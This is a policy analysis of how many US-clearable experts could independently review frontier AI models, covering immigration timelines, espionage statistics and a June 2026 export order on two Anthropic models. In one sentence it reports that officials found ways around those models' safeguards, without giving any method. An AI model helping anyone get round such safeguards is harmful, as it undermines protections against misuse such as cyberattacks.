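Conflicts of interest cut the pool the most. Ignoring them would raise the number of reviewers from 48 to 239, but many of those people would be judging their own employer, so they would not be outside reviewers. A looser rule that doubles the independent share from 20% to 40% is more realistic and would produce 96 reviewers. Opening clearances to non-citizens would produce at most 71. The actual number would be lower because many non-citizens, especially those from China, would probably fail the background check.

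The ranking of citizenship below willingness and pay is less certain. In this formula, the factor with the smallest share cuts the pool most, and the middle values are 67% for citizenship and 60% for willingness and pay. The 60% is a guess, so the order could easily be reversed. Citizenship may also matter more among independent experts than across the whole population, because many of them work at universities, where non-citizens probably make up a larger share than at the labs. If only half of the independent experts were citizens, the result would fall to 36 reviewers, and citizenship would cut the pool as much as secrecy does. Citizenship would have to exclude about 80% of them to cut the pool as much as conflicts of interest do, and that is well outside any plausible range.

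The citizenship requirement reduces the number of experts who could in principle be cleared more than the background check does. It rules out 660 of the 2,000 experts, and the background check rules out another 200.

Some barriers also take longer to change than others. An agency could offer consultants higher fees within months, and a researcher could sell shares in a developer, but becoming a US citizen usually takes years.

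## Is the pool of clearable experts shrinking?

The pool is probably not shrinking yet. The number of US citizens with frontier expertise is likely still rising, because the field has grown quickly and immigrants who arrived years ago are becoming citizens. The immigration restrictions of 2025 and 2026 could reduce that number from the early 2030s. But a shortage could come much sooner if the government starts to require clearances for reviews that do not need them today.

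The evidence for any trend is indirect. "Shrinking" could refer to the number of clearable experts, their share of the field, or their number relative to the demand for reviews, and these can move in different directions.

Suppose the field would have 3,000 experts in ten years, including 2,000 citizens. If immigration restrictions keep out 50 foreign researchers a year, the field will have 500 fewer experts, nearly all of whom would still have been non-citizens. The citizens' share rises from 67% to 80%, but the restrictions add no citizens. After ten years, the number of citizens also falls below what it would have been, because the missing researchers would have begun to naturalize.

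### From student visa to citizenship

For someone who comes to the US for a PhD, the usual path to citizenship is:

1. a student visa for the PhD, which typically takes five or six years;
2. up to three years of work on the same visa, under a program called Optional Practical Training (OPT);
3. an H-1B work visa, normally for up to six years;
4. a green card, for which the employer usually applies;
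5. five years as a permanent resident, or three if married to a US citizen, before applying for citizenship.

The wait for a green card varies most, because the law limits how many people born in any one country can get one each year. A researcher born in Mumbai who is now a Canadian citizen still waits in the Indian queue, unless their spouse was born in a country with a shorter one. The overall annual limits on employment-based green cards have not changed since 1990, according to CSET.

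Each applicant has a "priority date", usually the day the employer filed the first formal application. The State Department publishes cutoff dates every month, and only people with earlier priority dates can get a green card. In November 2026 the cutoff for EB-2, the advanced-degree category, was November 2013 for India, October 2021 for China and April 2025 for countries without their own queue, such as France (NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026)). EB-1, which covers outstanding researchers and people with extraordinary ability, had cutoffs in 2023 for India and China and no queue for France. Most of the cutoffs did not move in December, according to The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026).

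The table applies these dates to someone who finishes a PhD in December 2026. It assumes a priority date one year later, five years with a green card and six months for the citizenship application. Where there is no queue, it allows a year for the green card paperwork.

| Country of birth and category | Wait of people now reaching the front | Citizen in, if the wait stays the same | Citizen in, if cutoffs keep moving at the past year's pace |
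| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, EB-1 | No queue | 2034 | 2034 |
| France, EB-2 | 1 year 7 months | 2035 | 2034 |
| China, EB-1 | 3 years 3 months | 2036 | About 2040 |
| China, EB-2 | 5 years 1 month | 2038 | About 2050 |
| India, EB-1 | 3 years 9 months | 2037 | 2037 |
| India, EB-2 | 13 years | 2046 | About 2060 |

The last column is included because a cutoff date shows how long people at the front of the queue have waited, and newcomers may wait longer. UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025) gives EB-2 cutoffs of May 2013 for India and June 2021 for China. Over the next 11 months, the Indian date advanced by five and a half months and the Chinese date by four. One year is a poor basis for a forecast because the dates can change suddenly. According to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026), most countries had no EB-2 queue that month, while no Indian applicant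 could get an EB-2 green card.

The EB-1 rows are probably the better guide for frontier researchers, whose papers, citations and salaries are the kind of evidence that category requires. Someone who first joins the EB-2 queue can keep that priority date after qualifying for EB-1. A strong researcher from India or China might therefore become a citizen about ten years after the PhD, compared with seven or eight for a French researcher. An Indian researcher who can't get into EB-1 faces at least twice that delay, even though family ties to India are much less of an obstacle to a clearance than ties to China.

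By then, some of these people will have become managers or changed fields and will no longer have recent hands-on experience. Those who still have it may need another year or two to get a clearance.

The delay also limits how quickly immigration policy can affect the pool. Someone who gets a green card in December 2026 normally can't apply for citizenship until late 2031, or late 2029 if married to a citizen. New limits on visas and green cards can therefore have little effect on the number of new citizens before then.

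### Most researchers who came have stayed

A foreign researcher has to stay in the US for years to become clearable, and most leading Chinese researchers seem to do so. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to late 2025, 87 stayed at US institutions, ten moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three went to other countries. That is a loss of a little over 2% a year, during a period that included the pandemic, visa delays and several failed prosecutions of Chinese researchers.

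The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 79% and 92%. Everyone in it had already published at a top conference by 2019, so they may have been more settled than recent graduates. The few who leave can also matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Older data on a broader group also show high retention. The Institute for Progress reports that 87% of international students who earned computer science doctorates in 2017 intended to stay in the US. But immigration rules do drive some people out. In a survey the institute cites, a third of AI PhDs who had left the US called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision.

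A 2026 Hoover Institution study seems to suggest the opposite. It covers 356 researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the US, and most of them had returned to China.

But this sample can't show how many Chinese researchers leave the US, because it is drawn from the author lists of a Chinese company's papers. It would not include a researcher who graduated from Stanford and stayed in California to work for OpenAI. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the US and checked where they went, so their study is much better evidence on retention.

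Of the 271 authors whose careers the Hoover study could trace, 145 (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China. Chinese researchers can now reach the frontier of AI research without an American degree, which gives them less reason to come to the United States.

Retention is also a poor measure of how many Chinese-born researchers can get a clearance. If all 87 became US citizens, those with parents in China would still probably fail the background check. Losing an Indian or French researcher could therefore shrink the clearable pool more than losing an equally good Chinese one.

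### Are fewer researchers coming?

A smaller share of China's top researchers now comes to the US, but the number in the US has probably grown. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 56% of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2019 were at US institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones, and they see signs that more were choosing to stay in China by 2022. Carnegie's later count of NeurIPS 2025 authors found that 69% of those educated in China were still there.

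However, the conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, while the share of authors based in the US fell from 59% to about 34%. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of US-based authors more than doubled. The number of those educated in China would then have roughly tripled, because their share of US-based authors also rose.

This is a rough calculation from studies with slightly different methods. It can't show the effect of recent policy, because many of the foreign authors in 2025 had come to the US years earlier, when they started their PhDs. A fall in arrivals in 2025 or 2026 would take several years to show up in this kind of data.

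### Immigration policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government has tried to make it more expensive to hire foreign workers and harder for some of them to stay. Courts have blocked one of the largest changes, and others are still proposals.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which had typically cost employers $2,000 to $5,000. A federal judge struck it down on June 8, 2026, ruling that it was a tax Congress had not authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Trump extended the fee order by a year in September, while two appeals continued (Singh, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026).

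The $100,000 H-1B visa fee probably had little direct effect on AI researchers with American PhDs. It did not apply to people already in the US on student visas, and few employers paid it (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). It may still have discouraged some students from coming to the US.

A newer proposal would reach more of them. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap of 85,000 visas. The fee would also apply to petitions for graduates who switch from a student visa without leaving the country, according to *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (Cardman, 2026). The government is also considering a $100,000 fee for graduates who work under OPT (Barnes & Thornburg, *U.S. Considers New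 Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision*, 2026).

Frontier labs could afford these fees for researchers they badly want, but a small evaluation company might not. Universities would be exempt from the proposed H-1B fee, as Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) explains, and so would other employers not subject to the H-1B cap, which can include non-profit research organisations. The fee could therefore push foreign graduates towards universities, where they would be more independent than at a lab but have less chance to work on the largest models.

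The government has also restricted a step towards the green card. On October 8, 2026, it suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six large IT firms from PERM, the process in which an employer shows that no qualified American is available for a job (Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026)). The Labor Department said it would not accept new applications from these companies or process pending ones. It alleged fraud and wanted the companies to hire more Americans.

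The PERM suspension can hurt people already on the path to citizenship. An H-1B worker can generally stay beyond six years only with a green card application well under way. A Microsoft researcher in the fifth year of an H-1B might have to find another sponsor quickly or leave the country. EB-1 applicants don't need PERM, so the best-known researchers can still apply for green cards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the companies Reuters named.

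Another proposal would end the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers who lose their jobs can stay and look for new ones. Rahman, who reports this, also reports that Anthropic warned investors that the government might target the visas of the company's staff, a risk Anthropic linked to its public positions on AI regulation and safety.

In the same stock-market filing, Anthropic warned more generally that changes in immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic has already lost researchers. It does show that the company considers the risk important enough to disclose.

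### Where new clearable experts come from

Naturalization adds people to the pool every year, but perhaps not enough to replace those who leave. The earlier estimate of 2,000 uncleared frontier experts includes about 660 non-citizens. If they were spread evenly along a ten-year path to citizenship, and all stayed, about 66 would become citizens each year. After allowing for departures and failed background checks, perhaps 40 a year would be clearable. The current number may be lower because the labs have hired many people recently, and recent hires are nearer the start of the path.

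If 5% of the 1,140 clearable experts leave hands-on frontier work each year, the pool loses 57 people, and its growth would depend on Americans entering the field. The 5% rate is also a guess.

Some evidence suggests that more Americans are doing AI research. About a third of US-based NeurIPS authors had first degrees from American universities in both 2019 and 2025, and their number more than doubled as the conference grew. Most of them are probably citizens. But publishing at NeurIPS has become a weaker sign of frontier expertise, so the number of Americans who could review a frontier model may have grown more slowly.

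Training more US citizens to the doctoral level would help sooner than training more foreign students, because citizens are already eligible for a clearance when they graduate. An American who starts a PhD in 2027 could be available by about 2033, while a Chinese classmate might not become a citizen until the 2040s. The fastest source is probably Americans who already have most of the skills, such as physicists and software engineers who could learn to evaluate frontier models in a year or two.

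The labs are hiring former intelligence staff. This adds people with clearances but hardly any outside reviewers, because most of the hires lack expertise in frontier AI and all of them work for a developer.

### Could demand outgrow the pool?

Demand for cleared reviewers could rise much faster than supply. Most outside reviews currently need no clearance, so a small pool may be enough. That could change within months if the NSA classified more of the labs' findings or the government required auditors to see the results of its classified tests.

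The earlier estimate suggests that after a year of recruitment, there could be about 100 cleared experts who don't work for a developer. Most would have other jobs. If each of the 100 gave one month a year to reviews, they would supply about 100 person-months of work a year.

Suppose that each of the six companies that promised to hire auditors needed two reviews a year, each taking five cleared experts two months. That would take 120 person-months, slightly more than the whole pool could supply. Four reviews a year would take 240. These workloads are invented, but they show how a fairly modest requirement could create a shortage even while the number of clearable experts was growing.

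## What is the security case for nationality limits, and how have they been used on frontier AI?

The security case for nationality limits is strong for citizens of China and a few other states, and much weaker for citizens of allies such as Canada. Birthplace and foreign ties seem to predict espionage to some degree. But no public study appears to compare citizens with non-citizens who had the same access to secrets, so it is unclear how much security the citizenship rule itself adds.

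The government has put a nationality limit on specific frontier AI models once, for 18 days in June 2026. It used an export control, not a clearance requirement, and it seems to have worried more about what users could do with the models than about spies on the developer's staff.

### The case for drawing a line

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In January 2026, eleven US senators cited this kind of duty when they urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to ANI's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). A Chinese researcher in California who refused to tell an intelligence officer about a model's weaknesses could in theory be breaking Chinese law. The duty ends, at least on paper, when the researcher becomes a US citizen, because China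 then withdraws Chinese citizenship. This is one of the few arguments for basing limits on citizenship rather than on birthplace or family.

Pressure on relatives probably matters more than the law. A government may be able to pressure a researcher in San Francisco by threatening parents who still live under its control. The senators pointed to China's intimidation of people overseas, and Freedom House, a group that monitors political rights, has repeatedly ranked China among the worst governments for this. Clearance judges already assume that even a loyal person might give in to such threats.

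Investigators also have trouble checking the backgrounds of people who have lived abroad. The senators argued that China increasingly hides or plays down people's ties to the Communist Party, and that the Energy Department cannot vet so many applicants. Even citizens sometimes deceive investigators when they apply for clearances. The Washington Times (2008) reported on 11 Americans who had started spying since 2000, nine of whom had clearances. Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied.

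Someone who takes secrets to China or Saudi Arabia is also probably out of reach of US law, because the US has no extradition treaty with either country. People can also take knowledge home without committing a crime. There is no sign that the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who moved to China stole anything, but a former reviewer who made the same move would still remember how a developer's safeguards fail.

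Finally, wrongly excluding a good reviewer makes the review somewhat worse, but wrongly admitting a spy may do irreversible harm, such as exposing a method for breaking a widely used cipher. When one mistake could do that much harm, a crude rule can be better than a careful investigation. This reasoning fits the most dangerous findings well, but it is less convincing for, say, a developer's records of minor incidents.

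Most of these arguments are about particular countries. They give little reason to exclude a Canadian, since investigators can check a Canadian's background and Canada already shares secrets with the US. The argument about relatives also applies to naturalized citizens, which is why officials examine their foreign ties before granting a clearance.

### Native-born and naturalized spies

The best data on Americans who spied come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department research office. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 US citizens who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most passed or tried to pass secrets to a foreign government. Some leaked to the press, broke export laws or stole trade secrets.

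Of the 209 people, 159 were born in the US and 50 had naturalized. The naturalized share rose from 16% among those who began spying in the 1980s to 34% (23 of 67) among those who began between 1990 and 2015. An earlier edition of the study, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised, found nearly the same split, with 65% of the spies native-born.

Naturalized citizens made up only about 5% of all US citizens on average between 1990 and 2015, so they were heavily overrepresented at 34%. The more relevant comparison is with people who had access to something worth stealing, but Herbig does not report what share of them were naturalized. Naturalized citizens with access were about ten times as likely as native-born ones to become known spies if they made up 5% of that group, and about three times as likely if they made up 15%.

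Even an accurate figure for naturalized citizens would not show how risky non-citizens are. Herbig's database contains only Americans, and clearances go only to Americans, so citizens committed nearly all the known betrayals by cleared people. Because non-citizens have not had the same access, their small share of those betrayals doesn't show that they are safer than citizens, or that keeping them out has prevented much spying.

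Screening may also have lowered naturalized citizens' share of known spies. Officials reject many applicants with close relatives in hostile countries, so the naturalized citizens who hold clearances are the ones who looked safest.

Herbig's data on motives are more informative. "Divided loyalties", meaning an attachment to another country or cause, played some part for 17 of the 23 naturalized spies who began after 1990 and 13 of the 44 native-born ones. This supports the concern about foreign attachments, but many native-born spies had them too. Nineteen of the 44 had business, professional or social connections abroad, and 14 had cultural ties such as speaking a foreign language at home.

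Coercion was rare. It played some part for only two spies who began in the 1980s and two who began later, and it was not the main motive for any of them. About 60% of the spies who began after 1990 volunteered. These figures seem to weaken the argument about relatives, but they could also mean that the clearance system is good at rejecting people whom a foreign government could coerce. The data also end in 2015, before China passed its intelligence law.

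US citizens can flee, too. Herbig describes an American lawyer who worked at several government agencies and allegedly spied for Cuba. She moved to Sweden in 2002 and was still safe from extradition there when the study came out.

### Spies by birthplace

A larger count includes non-citizens but doesn't separate them from naturalized citizens. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the US, and 12 had unknown birthplaces. The foreign-born group includes, for example, an Iranian-born US citizen who tried to send Iran material on military jet engines. The list also includes fugitives and people awaiting trial, so not everyone on it has been convicted.

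More than half of the 1,485 had broken the Arms Export Control Act, often by selling guns to Mexican drug cartels. Without them, 670 people remain:

| Birthplace | Identified spies | Yearly chance of being an identified spy | Compared with US-born |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 296 | 1 in 26 million | 1 |
| All other countries | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million | 5 times |
| India | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million | 5 times |
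| Russia | 19 | 1 in 920,000 | 28 times |
| Taiwan | 27 | 1 in 780,000 | 33 times |
| China | 121 | 1 in 610,000 | 42 times |
| Iran | 60 | 1 in 170,000 | 153 times |

The last column uses Nowrasteh's rates, which probably understate the risk among immigrants because Nowrasteh divides the number of spies by foreign-born residents plus temporary visitors, including tourists. The rates imply about 66 million foreign-born people a year, roughly twice the average number living in the US. If tourists almost never spied, the rate for immigrants would be nine or ten times the native-born rate.

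Differences in access make the gaps hard to interpret. Most people in the US, wherever they were born, know nothing that a foreign government would pay for. Immigrants from China and Taiwan are unusually likely to work in science and engineering, so part of their higher rate probably reflects greater opportunity. A fair comparison would be between Chinese-born and American-born engineers with the same access, which Nowrasteh's data do not allow.

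The number of identified spies also depends on whom the government targets. Investigators identified 17 China-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Chinese spying may well have increased, but there were also more Chinese immigrants and more agents looking for Chinese spies. Nowrasteh adds that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries. This could help explain why people born in Canada, Britain and France are identified as spies at lower rates than native-born Americans.

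Ancestry alone does not seem to predict espionage. US-born Americans of Chinese descent made up about 1.1% of the population and 0.9% of native-born spies.

A ban based on birthplace would also have missed many spies. Of the 175 people who spied for China, again excluding the arms-export cases, 112 were born in China and 42 in the US. A ban on Chinese citizens would have missed more, since some of the 112 had presumably naturalized.

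Nowrasteh, who works at the pro-immigration Cato Institute, concludes that the risk justifies keeping out individuals who are likely to spy, but not banning immigration from China. The same data could support a stricter rule for access to frontier AI secrets, though not one that treats every foreign country alike. A few hundred people with that access could do far more damage than a few hundred random immigrants.

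### Two cases at AI companies

One employee of a frontier AI developer has been found guilty of taking AI secrets for the benefit of China, and another is charged with trying to record confidential conversations. Both are foreign citizens. Neither was an outside reviewer, and the charges don't concern classified information.

In the first case, the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* accused a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. According to the Justice Department, the engineer took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The engineer was found guilty at trial.

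Prosecutors said a Chinese start-up offered the engineer the job of chief technology officer within weeks of the first thefts (Fortune, 2024). The engineer travelled to China to help the company raise money and also founded another company there, without telling Google about either. These two undisclosed jobs were much better warning signs than citizenship. A check on outside work and travel might have caught the engineer, and would also catch an American who did the same.

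The allegations in the OpenAI case are still unproven. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that the employee had been charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid it in a conference room where people discussed confidential research, product plans and business opportunities, according to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026).

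The employee had a green card and had lived in the US for more than a decade before joining OpenAI in 2025. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, October 15, 2026) also mentions the employee's degree course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, job at Meta and part-time work for a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology.

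The government has not charged the employee with foreign espionage. It also had not said whether the employee acted alone or for a foreign state, according to the Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). A few days later, prosecutors alleged that the employee had been in contact with a Saudi royal and was arrested days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026)). If this is true, the case illustrates the argument about flight well.

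Export rules would not have kept this employee away from OpenAI's technology, because they generally treat green card holders like citizens. Limiting work on frontier models to citizens would have, but it would also exclude perhaps a third of the labs' researchers.

Two cases are too few to show how much riskier foreign employees are. If a third of the people with access are non-citizens and they are no riskier than anyone else, there is still a one-in-nine chance that two random cases would both involve non-citizens. Foreign suspects also probably attract more attention from investigators and the press, so the cases are not a random sample.

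The labs have responded partly with measures that apply to everyone. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to enter its superintelligence lab's building. Anthropic has told investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities. A nationality rule is little help against these applicants, because someone who can fake a name and a work history may also be able to fake a passport.

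### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The models had similar foundations, but Fable 5 was public and had extra safeguards, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. On June 12, the company received an order restricting foreign access to both, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Chow describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

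The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order. According to Just Security, it required a licence to send the models to any other country or to let any foreign person use them, even inside the US. It therefore covered a French customer in Paris, an Indian student in Boston and Anthropic's own researchers on work visas.

News reports disagree about which employees the order covered. Chow refers to "foreign-born" staff, which would include naturalized Americans. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) refers to "foreign national" staff, which would include green card holders. Just Security uses the legal term "foreign person", which excludes both groups. That term is probably the most accurate, because it matches how export rules normally work.

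Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of its users, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. It also cut off access for its foreign-person employees. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security, and officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. This suggests the government was worried about what users could get the models to do, such as help with a cyberattack. Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons. There is no public sign that a foreign employee had leaked or stolen anything.

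On June 30, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to Just Security, this decision applied only to those two models, so the government could impose the same controls on another model from any lab.

If the order had lasted, Anthropic would have needed licences to restore its foreign researchers' access. Under the ordinary rules for deemed exports, each application covers one person and includes a résumé. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

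The episode shows that a nationality limit can disrupt safety review even when nothing is classified. Outside testers who used ordinary customer accounts lost access along with everyone else, whatever their citizenship. The UK's AI Security Institute would have needed a licence to test either model, since the order covered every country and the published accounts mention no exception for safety work.

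A lab could apply such an order to outside reviewers more easily than to its customers, because it might have millions of customers but only a few dozen reviewers, whose passports it could check in a day. Reviewers who are US citizens or green card holders could then keep working while the lab applied for licences for the others.

The order does not show how much worse a review becomes when foreigners are excluded. For 18 days, only US persons inside Anthropic could work on the two models, but the company has not published what its safety teams failed to do or find in that time, and it could probably postpone most of the work until July. The order was also less strict than a clearance requirement, which would have excluded Anthropic's green card holders as well.

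### Barring foreign staff, or vetting them

Trump administration officials have floated a much broader limit, a ban on access to frontier models for foreign employees at all US labs, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. The industry objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 did not include the ban. The Anthropic order came soon afterward and revived fears that the government might still impose one.

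A ban on foreign staff would remove some of the people who produce the safety evidence that outside reviewers use. It would also shrink the future supply of reviewers, because people usually gain frontier expertise by working at a lab, and a foreign researcher who can't do so now won't have that experience after naturalizing.

But the administration also offered help that could let labs keep foreign researchers on sensitive work. About a week before the Anthropic order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on protecting their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Better vetting would give a lab more reason to trust those researchers.

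The labs could use the government's help with this vetting because they can't easily do it themselves. If a company in California hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate, state law gives the candidate a right to request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, since they don't want a possible spy to read a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

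As Just Security describes it, NSPM-11's vetting offer is for companies' employees and does not mention outside reviewers. A favourable result would not count as a clearance. It is also unclear how much vetting the agencies have done for the labs.

The October arrest gave new support to people who want tighter limits. *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) reports that advocacy groups warned that foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google threaten national security and that federal oversight is lacking. OpenAI had taken a different position before the arrest. Dwoskin and colleagues report that in April, Katrina Mulligan of its national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster path to citizenship for them. A faster path would increase the supply of reviewers who can hold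 clearances more than vetting by employers would, but it would do little for researchers whose parents live in China.

### Chinese citizens at the national laboratories

The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to batteries and AI. Senators including Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and James Risch want to bar Chinese citizens from the labs. They argued that Chinese access undermines the department's Genesis Mission, a large AI program that President Trump launched in late 2025.

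ANI, which relies on The Epoch Times, reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals "received clearance to work at these labs" in fiscal 2024. These were almost certainly approvals to enter a laboratory or use its unclassified facilities, not security clearances. Chinese citizens cannot hold clearances, and officials are very unlikely to have granted them 3,200 Limited Access Authorizations in a year.

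According to the same ANI report, a House investigation found about 2,000 Chinese citizens working inside the laboratories by 2025. This lower figure suggests that the 3,200 approvals may include short visits, although the two figures cover different periods and ANI does not explain how either was counted. The 3,200 excludes Chinese citizens with green cards, so the total number with access was probably higher.

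The House investigation also found more than 4,000 papers that US-funded researchers wrote with researchers at Chinese institutions, in fields such as quantum technology and AI. This may be a good reason to look harder at what the laboratories share, but published papers are open to everyone, so they are not evidence that anyone leaked secrets.

A ban would not reduce the number of cleared AI experts at the laboratories, because none of them are Chinese citizens. But it could make unclassified AI testing there slower or worse if some of the testers are Chinese citizens. The senators' point that the department can't properly vet thousands of people a year is a reasonable argument for admitting fewer of them. The argument is much weaker for the review of a frontier model, because the government might have to vet only five or ten people and could spend months on each.

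## Does limiting review to citizens make the review worse?

Limiting a review to US citizens probably makes it slightly worse when hundreds of people could do the work, but can make it much worse when the work depends on a skill few people have. Nobody appears to have measured the effect directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same safety evidence to a team of citizens and a team open to everyone, then comparing the problems each team finds.

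Without such a test, the best evidence comes from a simple calculation, research on scientific peer review, and the Manhattan Project. The reviewers' access also matters, because a citizens-only team that sees all the evidence could find more than a stronger team that reads only summaries.

### The best candidates in a smaller pool

Suppose 1,000 people could lead a safety review and 400 of them are citizens. Suppose their skill is unrelated to citizenship and follows a normal distribution, in which about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean. On average, the best of the 1,000 would be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 400 would be 2.97 above it. Limiting the review to citizens would therefore lower the expected skill of the best candidate by about 0.27 standard deviations.

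This loss is small even though the rule excludes 60% of the candidates, because a group of 400 still contains some exceptional people. There is also a 40% chance that the best of the 1,000 is a citizen, in which case the rule causes no loss. When the best candidate is not a citizen, the average loss is about 0.45.

The loss is larger in a small specialty. If 20 people know a particular interpretability method well and eight are citizens, the expected best falls by about 0.44, from 1.87 to 1.42. If only three people have a skill the review needs, and each has a 40% chance of being a citizen, the chance that none is a citizen is about 22% (0.6³).

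A citizen share of 40% is possible among NeurIPS authors but probably too low for the frontier labs, where the earlier estimate was about two-thirds. If two-thirds are citizens, the chance that none of the three specialists is a citizen falls to about 4%. The table shows the expected loss of skill, in standard deviations, for both shares.

| Candidates | Citizens among them | Loss for the best person | Average loss for the best five |
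| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 670 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Limiting review to citizens lowers the quality of a five-person team more than that of a single reviewer, especially in a small specialty. If only eight of the specialists are citizens, the fifth-best of them would on average be slightly worse than the typical specialist. A citizens-only rule might therefore work well for a review that needs one interpretability expert, but might not for a review that needs five.

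### What could make the loss larger or smaller

The bell curve may understate how far the best people are ahead of the rest. If skill followed an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, cutting 1,000 candidates to 400 would lower the expected best by 0.92 standard deviations, more than three times the drop under a bell curve. Cutting 20 to eight would lower it by 0.88. Scientific output is very unequal, which may be a reason to expect a heavy tail in reviewing skill too, but writing many influential papers and finding flaws in someone else's evidence are different skills.

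The model also assumes that whoever chooses the reviewers can tell who is best. In practice they would have to rely on interviews, publications and reputation. If those signals had a correlation of 0.5 with true skill, the loss in the large pool would halve to about 0.14, because they would often miss the best candidate even without the citizenship limit.

Skill may also be related to citizenship. Employers go to extra trouble and expense to hire foreign researchers, so those who get the jobs may be better on average than citizens. If non-citizens were 0.2 standard deviations better, the loss in the large pool would rise from 0.27 to about 0.4. But in MacroPolo's 2022 data, the US educated a larger share of the top 2% of researchers than of the top 20%, so citizens may be more common at the very top than the model assumes.

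Finally, several reviewers are only much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer gives a risk estimate with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average of *k* estimates is then

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

The typical error is the square root of this. If the reviewers' errors are independent, losing two of five reviewers raises the typical error by 29%. If *r* is 0.5, the error rises by only 5%, because the two who left would mostly have repeated the others' mistakes.

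A citizens-only rule would do more harm if citizens and non-citizens had different blind spots than if they had the same ones. For example, suppose a five-person team consists of a group of three and a group of two, and members' errors correlate at 0.5 within each group but only 0.2 between the groups. The team's typical error is then 13% lower than if every pair's errors correlated at 0.5.

Nationality is probably a weak guide to what an AI researcher will overlook. An American and a Chinese researcher who trained in the same laboratory at Berkeley may think more alike than two Americans who worked for different companies. An agency that wants reviewers who make different mistakes would do better to look at their methods and former employers.

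### Evidence from peer review

The calculation estimates how much skill a team loses, but not how many more problems it would miss. The closest available evidence on missed problems is research on how scientists judge papers and grant proposals. None of the studies below compares citizens with non-citizens, so they can only show what happens when a review has less expertise or different reviewers.

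#### Do closer experts find more problems?

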